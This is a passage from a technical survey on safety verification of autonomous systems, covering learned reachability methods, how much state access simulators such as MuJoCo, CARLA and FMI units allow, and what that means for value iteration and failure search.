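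*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee by bounding the residual over the whole region of interest. This limits how far the learned value can be from the true one, so the engineer gets one set that must contain every unsafe state and another that contains only unsafe states.

### Results up to 40 dimensions

In most later work, researchers try to improve the training. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists several changes, including building the final condition into the network's formula and adding examples from model predictive control, which plans control inputs by simulating their consequences. Such examples help with spacecraft docking, where the spacecraft has to reach the port while avoiding collisions. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that standard DeepReach training fails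 on this task, partly because the training signal almost vanishes far from the boundary.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the most dangerous kind of error, which is judging an unsafe state to be safe. DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, but in *ConDR*'s form of the equation, a positive residual pushes the learned margin above the true one and can cause this error. *ConDR* therefore trains the residual to stay slightly below zero, with an extra penalty that stops the network from labelling everything unsafe.

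On the six-variable chase, where the correct answer is known, DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states safe and ConDR only 0.06%, but ConDR labelled 0.65% of the safe states unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. An accurate set didn't make the controller reliable, however. Givens and colleagues started vehicles in states known to be safe and let the network take over whenever its margin reached zero. Against a trained pursuer, 7.8% of the runs using ConDR still ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% using DeepReach and 16% with no safety controller.

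Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their shifted equation never labels an unsafe state safe. The trained network only approximates that solution and still violated the required inequalities at 1–3% of sampled points. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, no correct answer is available for comparison. Its runs ended in a collision 5.2% of the time using ConDR, 8.1% using DeepReach and 8.5% with no safety controller, although some may have started in states where a collision was unavoidable.

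Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, go up to 40 variables. They return to value iteration but use a network in place of the table. Their method divides the run into time slices and works backwards from the last one. Within a slice, it repeats the update

$$
V(s,t) \leftarrow \min\Big\{ g(s),\; (1-\beta)\,V(s,t+\Delta) + \beta \max_u V(s',t) \Big\},
$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of a slice, $s'$ is the state a short step ahead, and $\beta$ is now a weight below 1. The later slice is already finished, so each exact update shrinks the remaining error in the current slice by at least the factor $\beta$. The method therefore converges like a discounted problem without reducing the importance of distant failures. For exact updates, Lee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true value as both time steps shrink to zero. The proof doesn't cover the error of the networks.

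They also choose training states near the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a state labelled safe and one labelled unsafe, because uniform samples rarely land close enough. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) likewise criticises DeepReach for using data inefficiently, especially on high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics.

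The table shows the best run of each method. "False-safe" is the share of safe-labelled states from which the learned controller failed. The last column gives the share of 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-variable space in which the learned boundary had the wrong number of curves.

| Method | False-safe, 13 variables | False-safe, 40 variables | Wrong boundary shape, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
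| DeepReach | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| DeepReach with model predictive control | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

The method with the fewest false-safe states at 40 variables had the wrong boundary shape most often, and in 9% of the slices it found no boundary. Those slices take up almost none of the 40-dimensional volume, so they hardly affect the false-safe rate, but a system that enters one gets no warning.

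The system is also easier to solve than one would expect with 40 variables. It has one "publisher" variable and 39 "subscriber" variables, and its structure is simple enough for a nearly explicit solution, which Lee and colleagues used as the reference.

Methods from reinforcement learning have reached even more variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists results with up to 112 variables, most of them laser scanner readings. These methods learn from simulated experience and need no formula for the dynamics. But in the survey's main comparison, all the methods that handle an adversarial disturbance need a formula, and none of them goes beyond ten variables. The 9- and 13-variable tests of Givens and colleagues have no adversary. An engineer who needs worst-case answers should therefore expect a much lower limit than 40 or 112 variables.

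### When a failed attempt reveals too little

Learned value functions are updated only at sampled states, and the network has to generalise to the rest. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2025) constructs problems in which learning this way takes exponentially long, even though the problems split into easy pieces.

They join $K$ independent logic puzzles into one large puzzle. Each small puzzle has a first variable with only one correct value, and the algorithm must set all $K$ of these before anything else. After each attempt, it learns only whether the complete solution works. It then discards every candidate value function that violates the value-iteration equation (the Bellman equation) at the states it just visited.

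If one of the first $K$ choices is wrong, the attempt fails, but the equation doesn't show which choice was wrong. Pinon and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's initial guesses favour the correct values no more than the wrong ones, it needs at least $2^{K-1}$ attempts on average, which is about 524,000 for 20 puzzles. A standard logic solver avoids this by identifying the few variables that caused a contradiction, so it can solve the puzzles almost separately.

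A search for failures has the same difficulty if a crash requires several independent faults and each run reports only whether it crashed. Almost every run then returns 0, whichever faults it contained. The pair tables of Corso and colleagues reduce this problem because they show which states are dangerous before the five-car training begins. Reporting a margin also helps, because a near miss then gives a different number from a wide miss.

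The proof concerns an idealised learner that eliminates hypotheses, whereas practical systems train neural networks. Pinon and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the weakness to be common in practice, because real problems often combine several smaller ones. A complete sweep of value iteration would not have to guess, but its table would include every partial solution, and their number is also exponential.

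### An aircraft that steers by camera

Listing every state seems impossible for a controller that works from camera images, because a single image contains a huge number of pixel values. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) gets around this for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula turns these estimates into steering. Failure means leaving the runway, whose edge is 10 metres from the centreline in the main example.

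The state can leave out the pixels because the simulator's image depends only on the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day and the cloud cover. These also determine the network's estimates and the steering. The state therefore has three variables for the aircraft's position and heading, one for the time of day (morning, evening or night) and one for the cloud cover (clear or overcast).

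No formula connects these five variables to the steering, so Chakraborty and colleagues rendered about a million images in the X-Plane flight simulator, recorded TaxiNet's steering for each, and trained DeepReach on the results. They still computed the aircraft's motion from equations. The process took about 15 hours, of which training took only two. A grid would have taken about 19 hours, so the network saved little time at this size. Simulating a complete run from each of the million states would have taken about 70 days, because every run needs many images.

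The researchers used the learned set to find specific faults. From one position in the morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position, so an engineer who looked only for poor visibility would have missed this fault. From other positions, taxiing was more dangerous at night because TaxiNet couldn't detect the centreline. Clouds made little difference, probably because TaxiNet averages and shrinks each image before using it.

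The search covers only the conditions the engineers chose as variables. A fault that depends on fog or a wet runway can't appear in the current set, and including those conditions would need new variables and new images. Chakraborty and colleagues tried one network for all five runways, but the training was unstable, so they trained one for each. As with any DeepReach result, the boundary of each set isn't guaranteed to be accurate without a further check.

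X-Plane can show the view from any position and heading, at any time of day, without first simulating a run that leads there. This accounts for most of the time saved compared with complete runs.

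## Why value iteration needs a simulator that can be set to any state

Unlike X-Plane, many simulators can start only from a few standard conditions, and nobody can start a test with a physical car already moving at 20 metres per second in the middle of a junction. In these cases, value iteration can fill only some entries of the table.

### Five degrees of access

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define a *generative model* as a randomised program that takes any state and action and returns a next state, drawn with the correct probabilities. It gives less information than a table of those probabilities, but more than a single unbroken run with no way back. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compare several kinds of access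 between these extremes. Together, the two papers give this scale:

| Degree of access | What the analyst can do | Name in learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | Compute how likely each next state is | explicit model |
| Set-state access | Place the simulator in any chosen state and run it from there | generative model, global simulator |
| Return access | Go back to a state that an earlier run visited | local simulator |
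| Start-only reset | Restart from the standard starting conditions | online or episodic access |
| No reset | Continue one unbroken run | irreversible experience |

Suppose a simulator of the five-position chain starts at position 2, and an analyst wants the outcomes from position 1. With set-state access, the analyst places the system at position 1 and tosses the coin. With return access, a run must first reach position 1, but the analyst can then return there as often as necessary. With start-only reset, every attempt begins at position 2, and only half move to position 1 on the first toss. With no reset, the run soon ends at position 0 or 4, and the analyst learns nothing more.

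With return access, the analyst can restore a saved snapshot without understanding the state it holds, so the snapshot can be an unreadable block of memory. Set-state access requires the analyst to write a valid description of a state that may never have occurred in any run.

### From one update to every state

The argument that value iteration needs set-state access has four premises:

1. To update the entry for $s$, value iteration needs the outcomes of one step from $s$.
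2. If the simulator is the only source of those outcomes, someone has to run it from $s$.
3. A sweep updates every state on the list.
4. Ordinary runs never pass through most of the states on the list.

The simulator therefore has to start from states that no run has visited, which only set-state access allows.

In the left turn with two cars, ordinary runs cover little of the list of states. A thousand runs of twenty steps each visit at most 20,000 of the 810,000 states, or 2.5%. The true share is lower because runs repeat each other. The other driver behaves normally in all twenty steps with probability 0.976²⁰, so about 62% of the runs from any one start are identical. Some listed states can't occur at all. For example, the grid includes states where the self-driving car crosses the junction at 20 metres per second. In the simulation of Corso and colleagues, the cars' normal acceleration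 is at most 3 metres per second squared, so a self-driving car that starts from rest would need 67 metres to reach that speed and never crosses the junction that fast.

An engineer who knows the equations of motion doesn't need the simulator, because the equations give the outcome from any state. But engineers often have equations for only part of the system. In the taxiing study, for example, the researchers had equations for the aircraft's motion but still needed X-Plane for the camera images. Engineers can write a substitute model for the missing part and evaluate it at any state, but the results are then only as accurate as that model.

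Recorded runs are another source of outcomes. If runs have left a state 1,000 times and 20 of those steps led to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.02. This works well for states that runs visit often, but it gives no estimate for states they never visit, and rare disturbances take many visits to appear. In the left turn, four of the seven disturbances have probability 0.001 each, so seeing all four takes an average of about 2,100 visits to a state.

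*Q-learning*, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also works without setting the simulator to a chosen state. After each step of a run, it adjusts the entry for the state and action just used towards the reward plus the value of the state just reached. But an entry changes only when a run visits its state, and the standard proof that the entries converge assumes that runs keep trying every action in every state. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a web page that sorts theoretical results by the kind of access they assume, lists a 1999 analysis of Q-learning under generative models and a 2006 result for a single unbroken run, where the experience needed grows with the number of states times the number of actions. The 2006 result limits how often the agent acts badly during its run, but it doesn't guarantee correct values for states the run never visits.

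An engineer who cares about only one starting state can ignore every state that can't be reached from it. If the system is also small and discrete, the simulator only needs to be able to return to states it has already visited. The engineer tries every disturbance from the starting state and saves each new state that results, then returns to each saved state and does the same, until no new states appear. The engineer then has every reachable state and the outcome of every disturbance there, so value iteration can compute the exact failure probability.

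In a continuous system, this search may never reach the same state twice. States count as different even if a car's position differs by only a millimetre, so there can be 80 quadrillion of them after twenty steps. A grid has a limited number of points, but a run almost never lands exactly on one. Computing a value for every grid point therefore requires setting the simulator to each point directly, even in regions that runs visit often.

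A compromise is to save one visited state in each grid cell and let it stand for the whole cell. The simulator then only has to be able to return to saved states, but the table covers only the cells the search has reached, and the engineer can't easily tell when to stop. A search that has covered 5% of the cells may have barely begun, or it may have found nearly every reachable cell. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes this problem and one remedy, which is to stop when more samples hardly increase coverage.

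If a simulator can't save snapshots but always responds identically to the same inputs, an engineer can return it to an earlier state by replaying the inputs that led there. To reach a new state this way, the engineer first has to find inputs that lead to it, which is the same kind of search as finding inputs that lead to a crash.

Value iteration on a full grid needs set-state access if a black-box simulator is the only source of outcomes. With only return access, an engineer can still build an exact table for a small discrete system, or a rougher and possibly incomplete one for a continuous system.

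### The price of placing the simulator

Filling the table for two cars takes 810,000 × 7 = 5.67 million one-step simulations. The engineer can store the outcomes and reuse them in later sweeps, so the simulator only has to run once for each combination of state and disturbance. At one microsecond per step, all the simulations take less than six seconds.

Placing the simulator can take far longer than the step itself, since it may involve loading a scene, positioning the vehicles and starting the driving program. If each placement takes one second, the 5.67 million placements take about 66 days. The time depends heavily on the details:

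| Set-up, at one second per placement | Time |
|---|---|
| Two cars, one placement for every state and disturbance | 66 days |
| Two cars, one placement per state, then a fast snapshot for the seven disturbances | 9 days |
| Two cars, with the other driver's intention to turn added to the state | 131 days |
| Two cars, with disturbances that the simulator draws at random | 53 years |
| Three cars | 1,100 years |

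In the fourth row, the engineer can't choose the disturbance, so has to repeat the step about 2,100 times per state before every disturbance has occurred. A simulator that can be set to any state is much more useful if it also takes the disturbance as an input.

The placements are independent, so 66 copies of the simulator could finish the first row in a day. For three cars, even 1,000 copies would take more than a year.

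### What other methods require

The survey by Corso and colleagues compares several families of methods for finding failures, which differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What the simulator has to allow | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | One step from every listed state | Scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces |
| Path planning | Exact replay of part of a run, or a start in a given state | Handles randomness poorly, and long runs can require enormous search trees |
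| Many reinforcement learning methods | Restarting and stepping forward | Can need many runs and delicate training |
| Black-box optimisation | A safety score for each sequence of disturbances | The space of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |

Path planning treats the disturbances as steering inputs and searches for a route from the start to the failure set. One such method, the rapidly exploring random tree, grows a tree of runs from states it has already reached, so it only needs a simulator that can return to those states. A probabilistic roadmap instead builds separate route segments and then connects them. Connecting them is difficult with a black-box simulator because the end of one segment has to match the start of another.

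Black-box optimisation doesn't need to read or set the simulator's state, so it can be used when a supplier keeps the simulator's internals private. It scores each run, for example by the smallest distance between two cars. Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method has the same requirements.

Methods that need less access to the simulator usually reuse less of what they simulate. An optimiser that receives one score for a twenty-step run has no information about which step made the run dangerous, but a path planner can go back to a dangerous moment and try something else from there.

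### Finding a crash by replaying inputs

Go-Explore is a reinforcement learning algorithm built around return access. It keeps a pool of situations it has reached, picks one, goes back to it and explores from there. It became known for setting records on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete several tasks before earning any reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) adapted this to a car driving at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the search chooses six numbers: two components each for the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity. The simulator only has to restart from a given initial state, advance one step, and report whether the run has ended. It also returns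 the probability of each action, so the search can favour more likely failures.

The original Go-Explore identifies a situation by a compressed version of the simulator's state. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to treat the simulator as a black box, so they identified each situation by its step number and a rounded version of the latest action. To return to a situation, their algorithm restarts the run and repeats the actions that led to it.

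The hardest scenario lasts up to 100 steps, and the search isn't guided by the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer report that Go-Explore found failures in scenarios where neither a tree search nor deep reinforcement learning found any.

Searching by replay is slower than searching with snapshots. Going back once to each of the first 100 moments of a run repeats 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps with replay and none with snapshots. The black-box labels also lose information. A pedestrian near the car and one far from it can have the same label if their latest actions are similar, so the values that the algorithm stores for each label only help it decide where to explore next and aren't failure probabilities of states.

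After finding a crash, Koren and Kochenderfer look for a more likely version of it. They train a neural network on runs that begin just before the crash, then move the starting point back one step at a time until it reaches the beginning of the original run. Like value iteration, this method works backwards from failure, but it follows one known path instead of covering every state.

### Planning without the list

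With a simulator that can be set to any state, the computation needed to choose an action need not depend on the number of states. Kearns and colleagues proved this with an algorithm called *sparse sampling*, which chooses a good action for a single state $s$. It runs the simulator $C$ times from $s$ with each of $k$ actions, repeats this from each resulting state, and continues for $H$ steps. It then works back to $s$, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state. This is value iteration on a small random tree instead of the full list of states.

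The number of simulator calls is roughly

$$
(kC)^H .
$$

With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes 3.2 million simulator calls, and looking twenty steps ahead takes about $10^{26}$. These counts don't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite.

The proven guarantee requires far larger trees than these. For two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.9, and an allowed error of 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 101 steps and more than $10^{1300}$ simulator calls. Taking fewer samples deeper in the tree reduces the running time to about its square root, which is still far too long. Merging identical states at the same depth helps more when runs from $s$ can reach only a few states.

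Kearns and colleagues also showed that the exponential growth with $H$ is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, every state offers two actions, and one randomly chosen final state contains the only reward. After 20 steps there are about a million possible final states. With set-state access, the algorithm can inspect any of them directly, but it still has to search for the one with the reward.

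Estimating the failure probability of a fixed system doesn't require the tree, because there is no best action to find and plain Monte Carlo runs are enough. The tree is useful when the question involves a choice, such as whether the environment can force a crash. In the left turn, each disturbance has a single outcome, so $C$ can be 1, but twenty steps still give 80 quadrillion sequences.

The theorem assumes a generative model, but the algorithm runs the simulator only from $s$ and from states the simulator has just produced. Return access is therefore enough, provided a run can start in $s$.

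### What going back adds to starting over

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) asked what return access can achieve that start-only reset might not. They studied learning in huge state spaces, where a family of candidate value functions, such as neural networks, replaces the table. To test whether a candidate satisfies the value-iteration equation, the learner has to compare the candidate's value at a state with the average value of the possible next states.

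Suppose the next state has value 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a candidate value function correctly gives the current state a value of 0.5. If the simulator can only be reset to the start, the learner may never reach this state again, so it has only one next state to compare. The squared error is then 0.25 whether that next state's value is 0 or 1, even though the candidate is correct. If the simulator can be set back to this state, the learner can sample 100 next states and average their values, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.0025.

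Earlier algorithms for start-only reset dealt with this problem, known as *double sampling*, by making the strong assumption that updating any candidate in the family gives another function in the family. With return access, Mhammedi and colleagues only need the family to contain the correct value function and the system to have low *coverability*. A system has low coverability if there is a fixed distribution over states and actions such that no policy visits any state-action pair far more often than the distribution does. Under these assumptions, the number of runs grows only polynomially. Their first algorithm takes too much computation to be practical, and a faster one needs stronger assumptions.

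Return access can also make the computation easier, as Rohatgi and Foster showed for systems with many possible observations but few underlying states. An algorithm with return access only has to predict quantities that depend on one observation, which is a weaker requirement than predicting a quantity that depends on two observations at once, as it must with start-only reset.

But more access doesn't always help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered learners that have a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. They constructed a kind of combination lock with $H$ steps and two buttons. One secret sequence of presses earns a reward, and any wrong press leads to a dead end. The learner sees a new image after every press, so it can't tell whether its presses so far have been correct.

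Even with a simulator that can be set to any state, the number of samples needed to open this lock grows exponentially with $H$, at least for deterministic algorithms that have to return one of the candidate policies. At each step after the first, the right track has about $2^H$ possible images and the dead end has $2^{2H}$, so with 20 steps, only about one in a million randomly chosen images belongs to the right track. A crash that requires one particular sequence of disturbances would be hard to find for the same reason if the engineer couldn't tell which states were close to it.

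One possible remedy is to start from states chosen at random from a fixed, varied collection, such as a library of recorded traffic scenes. Theorists call these starts *μ-resets*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that μ-resets alone can require exponentially many samples. For systems with few underlying states, a polynomial number is enough if μ-resets are combined with return access and the collection covers the possible next states well enough.

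Their exponential bound for μ-resets allowed for the best possible policy to be missing from the candidates. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, showed that including it doesn't remove the exponential growth. The number of samples is exponential in $H$ under one definition of good coverage and exponential in $\sqrt H$ under a stricter one. For $H = 100$ steps, that means $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) samples under the first definition and $2^{10}$ (about 1,000) under the second, ignoring constants that can be large.

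Li's algorithm achieves the lower rate by working backwards in blocks of $\sqrt H$ steps. It tries random actions within a block, then follows the policy it has already learned for the later blocks. Errors can multiply only at the boundaries between blocks, whereas in an earlier method that learned one step at a time, they could multiply at every step.

### Text that can resume from any word

Value iteration can be impossible even with perfect access, as when a language model writes an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each step adds one *token*, a word or part of a word. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that return access requires no special simulator in this setting, because anyone can feed the prompt and a partial answer back into the model. An engineer can also type a partial answer that the model would never write,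 which amounts to set-state access. The transition probabilities are known because the model computes the probability of every next token.

Listing every state is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. A table usually saves work because many paths pass through the same state, but here only one path leads to each state, since two different partial answers of the same length never lead to the same text.

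Researchers therefore estimate the chance of success only from selected partial answers. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, do this while training models to solve mathematics problems. From a partial solution $s$, they sample $K$ continuations and count how many reach the correct answer:

$$
\hat V(s) = \frac{\text{number of correct continuations}}{K} .
$$

If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a reasoning step, that step probably helped, and training reinforces it. The standard method, PPO, instead trains a second neural network to predict these values. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this network was hardly better than chance at ranking alternative steps. Their method matched the peak accuracy of the methods they compared it with in as little as a third of the time. They took the idea from a 2015 algorithm that few people could use, because most reinforcement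 learning environments don't allow resets to intermediate states.

The estimates have Monte Carlo error. With 100 continuations and a true chance of success of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Many reasoning steps change the chance of success only slightly. Measuring a change from 0.50 to 0.52 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 5,000 continuations from each of the two partial answers. *TPPO* (2026) reduces the computation needed for a similar analysis by sampling continuations at only a few fixed positions along each answer.

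Another approach needs only complete answers. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) looked for phrases that often appear in failed solutions, and estimated the value of the states where a phrase occurs from the success rate of all answers containing it. When a small model was solving school mathematics problems, only 5.6% of the 591 answers containing "Let's recheck" were correct. This average combines many different partial answers, some of which may be much more likely to succeed than others. It also doesn't show that the phrase causes failure, since a model may write it after it has already gone wrong. One could test whether it does by returning to the text just before the phrase and comparing continuations with and without it.

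Even for text, the restored state may differ slightly from the original. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, warns that feeding the text back in isn't equivalent to resuming the original computation, which also includes cached intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ. The problem is larger when the model can use tools, because restoring the text doesn't restore anything outside the conversation. If the model deletes a file and the engineer then restores the text from before the deletion, the file is still missing.

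## What actual simulators allow to be set and restored

Restoring one part of a simulator's state leaves the rest as it was, so how much of a value-iteration table an engineer can fill depends on where the simulator keeps its state and which parts an outside program can read and write.

### A physics engine with its state in one place

MuJoCo, a physics engine that researchers use to simulate robots, comes close to full set-state access. MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter lists everything that affects the next step:

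| Part of the state | Example |
|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Where a robot's arm is and how fast it is moving |
| Actuator activations | How strongly a simulated muscle is working |
| History buffer | Recent control and sensor values, if the model includes delays |
| Time and plugin state | The simulated clock |
| User inputs | Motor commands, or a push on the robot |
| Warm-start data | The accelerations from the previous step |

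One function copies these values out and another writes them back. Two simulations with the same values produce identical next steps. The engineer can also write values that no run has produced, which value iteration requires.

The warm-start data are easy to overlook. When bodies touch, MuJoCo solves an optimisation problem iteratively to find the contact forces, using the previous step's accelerations as its first guess. The problem has only one solution, so if the solver runs to convergence, a different guess changes at most the last digits of the result. But in many physical systems such differences grow exponentially. A difference of a trillionth of a metre that doubles every tenth of a second exceeds a metre after four seconds. An engineer who restores a state without the warm-start data may therefore fail to reproduce a crash. This hardly affects value iteration, which takes only one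 step from each state.

MuJoCo also suits value iteration because it can reuse calculations. If several tests start from the same positions and velocities and differ only in the control input, collision detection has to run only once. According to the documentation, this kind of reuse saves about a factor of two.

Two MuJoCo features can cause errors when saving or setting a state. MuJoCo can put resting bodies to sleep to save time, and a sleeping body depends on stored results that aren't in the table above. To save the state exactly, the engineer has to copy the engine's whole data structure. MuJoCo also resets the simulation automatically when a value is invalid or too large. If a hand-written state triggers a reset, the next step starts from the model's default position, and value iteration stores the wrong result for that state.

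The list covers only what the engine keeps. A control program that runs outside MuJoCo has its own timers and estimates, which the engineer has to save separately. In most other simulators, according to the documentation, even the physical state is often spread across several software objects.

### Placing cars is easier than restoring traffic

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator in which a server runs the simulation and client programs send it commands. Its *Python API reference* lists commands that teleport a car to a chosen position and orientation and give it a target velocity. An engineer could use them to place two cars at almost any grid point of the left-turn problem.

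The other drivers are harder to set. A client-side program called the Traffic Manager controls them. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager* page, it stores a planned path for each car and picks a random direction at junctions. The other driver's intention to turn, which is part of the state in the left-turn problem, would be somewhere in that stored path, and teleporting the car doesn't set it. *Reproduction of Real-World Scenarios in CARLA*, a 2025 paper, reports that users could set only the start and destination of cars under the Traffic Manager.

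Even reloading the world can leave old state behind, because the command destroys every car and pedestrian but does not stop a running Traffic Manager.

CARLA can also record a run and play it back from any second, but this doesn't provide return access because playback only moves the cars and pedestrians to their recorded positions. When playback ends, according to CARLA's *Recorder* page, the cars switch to autopilot and the pedestrians stop. Suppose a pedestrian crossed the road safely in the original run, and the engineer ends playback halfway through the crossing. The pedestrian now stands still in the middle of the road, and a car could hit them there, causing a collision that the original run would not have produced.

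To restore a complete scene, the engineer therefore has to restart the simulation and repeat all the inputs. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same run.

### When the same inputs give different runs

By default, each step in CARLA covers as much simulated time as the server needs to compute it, so a busy processor produces longer steps and a different run. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* page, repeatable physics requires that the client trigger every step, that the step length be fixed, and that the engineer reload the world before each repetition. Commands should be sent in batches, because an overloaded server can lose commands sent individually. The Traffic Manager also needs a fixed random seed, an option that CARLA (2020) announced with version 0.9.11.

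Reloading makes replay slower. Going back once to each of the first 100 moments of a run takes 100 reloads on top of the 4,950 repeated steps.

Chance, Lemaignan and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how closely repeated runs of an earlier version of CARLA matched. In some conditions, paths deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres. They considered 1 centimetre acceptable, and CARLA stayed within that limit only if the computer's load was at most 75% and the run stopped at the first collision. Newer versions may do better, but an engineer would be wise to repeat the measurement on their own machine.

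Graphics processors add another source of variation. NVIDIA's *Reproducibility and Determinism* page for Isaac Lab, its robot-learning software, warns that a change in the order of operations can alter the last bits of a result, which can make runs diverge. The order matters because computers round after every operation. In double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1.

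Value iteration can handle random outcomes by averaging over many repetitions of each step. But if the variation comes from the computer's load, the averages depend on that load, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the traffic is.

### Saving the state as an optional feature

Engineers often build a whole-vehicle simulation from component models made by different suppliers. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a free standard for exchanging such models. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* says more than 230 tools support it. A supplier delivers each model as a *functional mock-up unit*, a ZIP file containing a description and compiled or source code. By design, the standard doesn't prescribe how the unit stores its variables.

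A unit can optionally include functions that save its internal state and restore it later. Simulink, a widely used modelling program, offers this as a check box in its export window. Units exported with the box checked carry two flags, which indicate that an outside program can save and restore the state and convert it into data to store. The engineer can't write a new state in this form, so the feature provides return access but not set-state access.

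The flag only declares whether a unit can save and restore its state. In a 2021 forum post, *FMUs generated in OpenModelica*, a user wanted to resume a simulation partway through, but the modelling tool OpenModelica had exported the unit with the flag set to false. Changing it to true by hand didn't work, presumably because the code for saving and restoring state was missing. Tavella, in *FMU export improvment*, had earlier asked for the same feature on behalf of the energy company EDF, which wanted to combine OpenModelica units in a larger simulation. A combined simulation can restore an earlier state directly only if all its units can. If one unit out of ten can't, the engineer has to restart that unit and replay its inputs.

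The standard's several interface types differ in how much an engineer can set. A *co-simulation* unit advances its own model and hides the details. A *model exchange* unit relies on an outside solver to advance its model, and that solver sets the continuous state variables. An engineer can therefore set positions and speeds directly, but may not be able to set discrete variables, such as a controller's current mode.

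### Hardware and physical tests

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* rig, engineers connect a real control computer to a simulated vehicle. The computer receives simulated sensor signals and sends steering and braking commands back to the simulation. The engineers can set the simulated vehicle to any state, but the real computer has its own clock, timers and estimates of the surrounding traffic. They can usually restart it, then feed it a plausible sequence of signals until it reaches the situation they want to test.

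The rig also has to run in real time. If each of the 5.67 million 0.18-second steps for the two-car table needs a 3.6-second lead-in, a single rig takes 248 days to run them all. Running steps in parallel requires buying more rigs.

On a test track, a driver can bring a car to roughly the right position and speed, but can't set the exact temperature of the brakes or undo the wear on the tyres. Both affect stopping distance. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres. If heat or wear reduces the braking to 7 metres per second squared, it needs 28.6 metres, which can turn a near miss into a collision. Even start-only reset is approximate, because the brakes cool between tests but the tyres stay worn, and after a serious crash the engineers may need another car.

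### Which kinds of access remain

These systems have three separate obstacles, and each removes different kinds of access:

| Obstacle | Set-state access | Return access | Start-only reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state lies in many components | Only if the engineer can write to all of them consistently | Yes, if a snapshot captures all of them at the same moment, or by replay | Yes, if the restart covers all of them |
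| Outsiders can't write the state | No | Yes, by snapshot or replay | Yes |
| Repeated runs differ | Yes, but each step needs many repetitions | By snapshot only | Yes, but each run turns out differently |

The obstacles are worse in combination. Replay can rebuild the state of a program whose state the engineer can't set directly, such as the sealed ACAS X software, but only if runs are repeatable. If they aren't, the engineer needs a snapshot. A hardware rig whose computer has slightly irregular timing and no way to save its memory allows neither replay nor snapshots, so it can only be reset to its starting state.

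### States that no run could reach

One danger of set-state access is that an engineer can write a state that could never occur. For instance, a coarse grid of heights might put a car's wheels 5 centimetres inside the road. A physics engine that corrects this overlap in one step of 0.01 seconds has to push the car upwards at 5 metres per second. If the car then lands on another car, the table will contain a failure that the driving program did not cause.

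Contradictions inside the driving program are harder to notice. Such programs usually track other cars with a filter, which combines its previous estimate with each new measurement. Suppose the engineer places a car 20 metres away, but the filter's estimate is still 40 metres. If the filter corrects 30% of its error in each step, the error falls from 20 metres to 14 after one step and 3.4 after five. For most of a second, the program uses a distance that is much too large, so it may pull out and crash. In an ordinary run, the filter would have tracked the car from further away and had a nearly correct estimate.

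In an exact and complete table, these false failures couldn't affect the entries for possible states, because a run that starts in a possible state never enters an impossible one. With interpolation they can, because the value for a possible state may be averaged from grid points that include impossible states. Suppose a car is 42.5 metres away, the filter's estimate is also 42.5, and the grid has points at 40 and 45 metres for both variables. The four surrounding corners each get a weight of 0.25, and at one of them the car is at 40 metres while the estimate is 45. If the program always crashes from that corner and never from the other three, the interpolated failure probability is 0.25, even if the true one is 0.

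Leaving the filter out of the state is worse, because it breaks the Markov property, just as leaving out the driving program's timer would.

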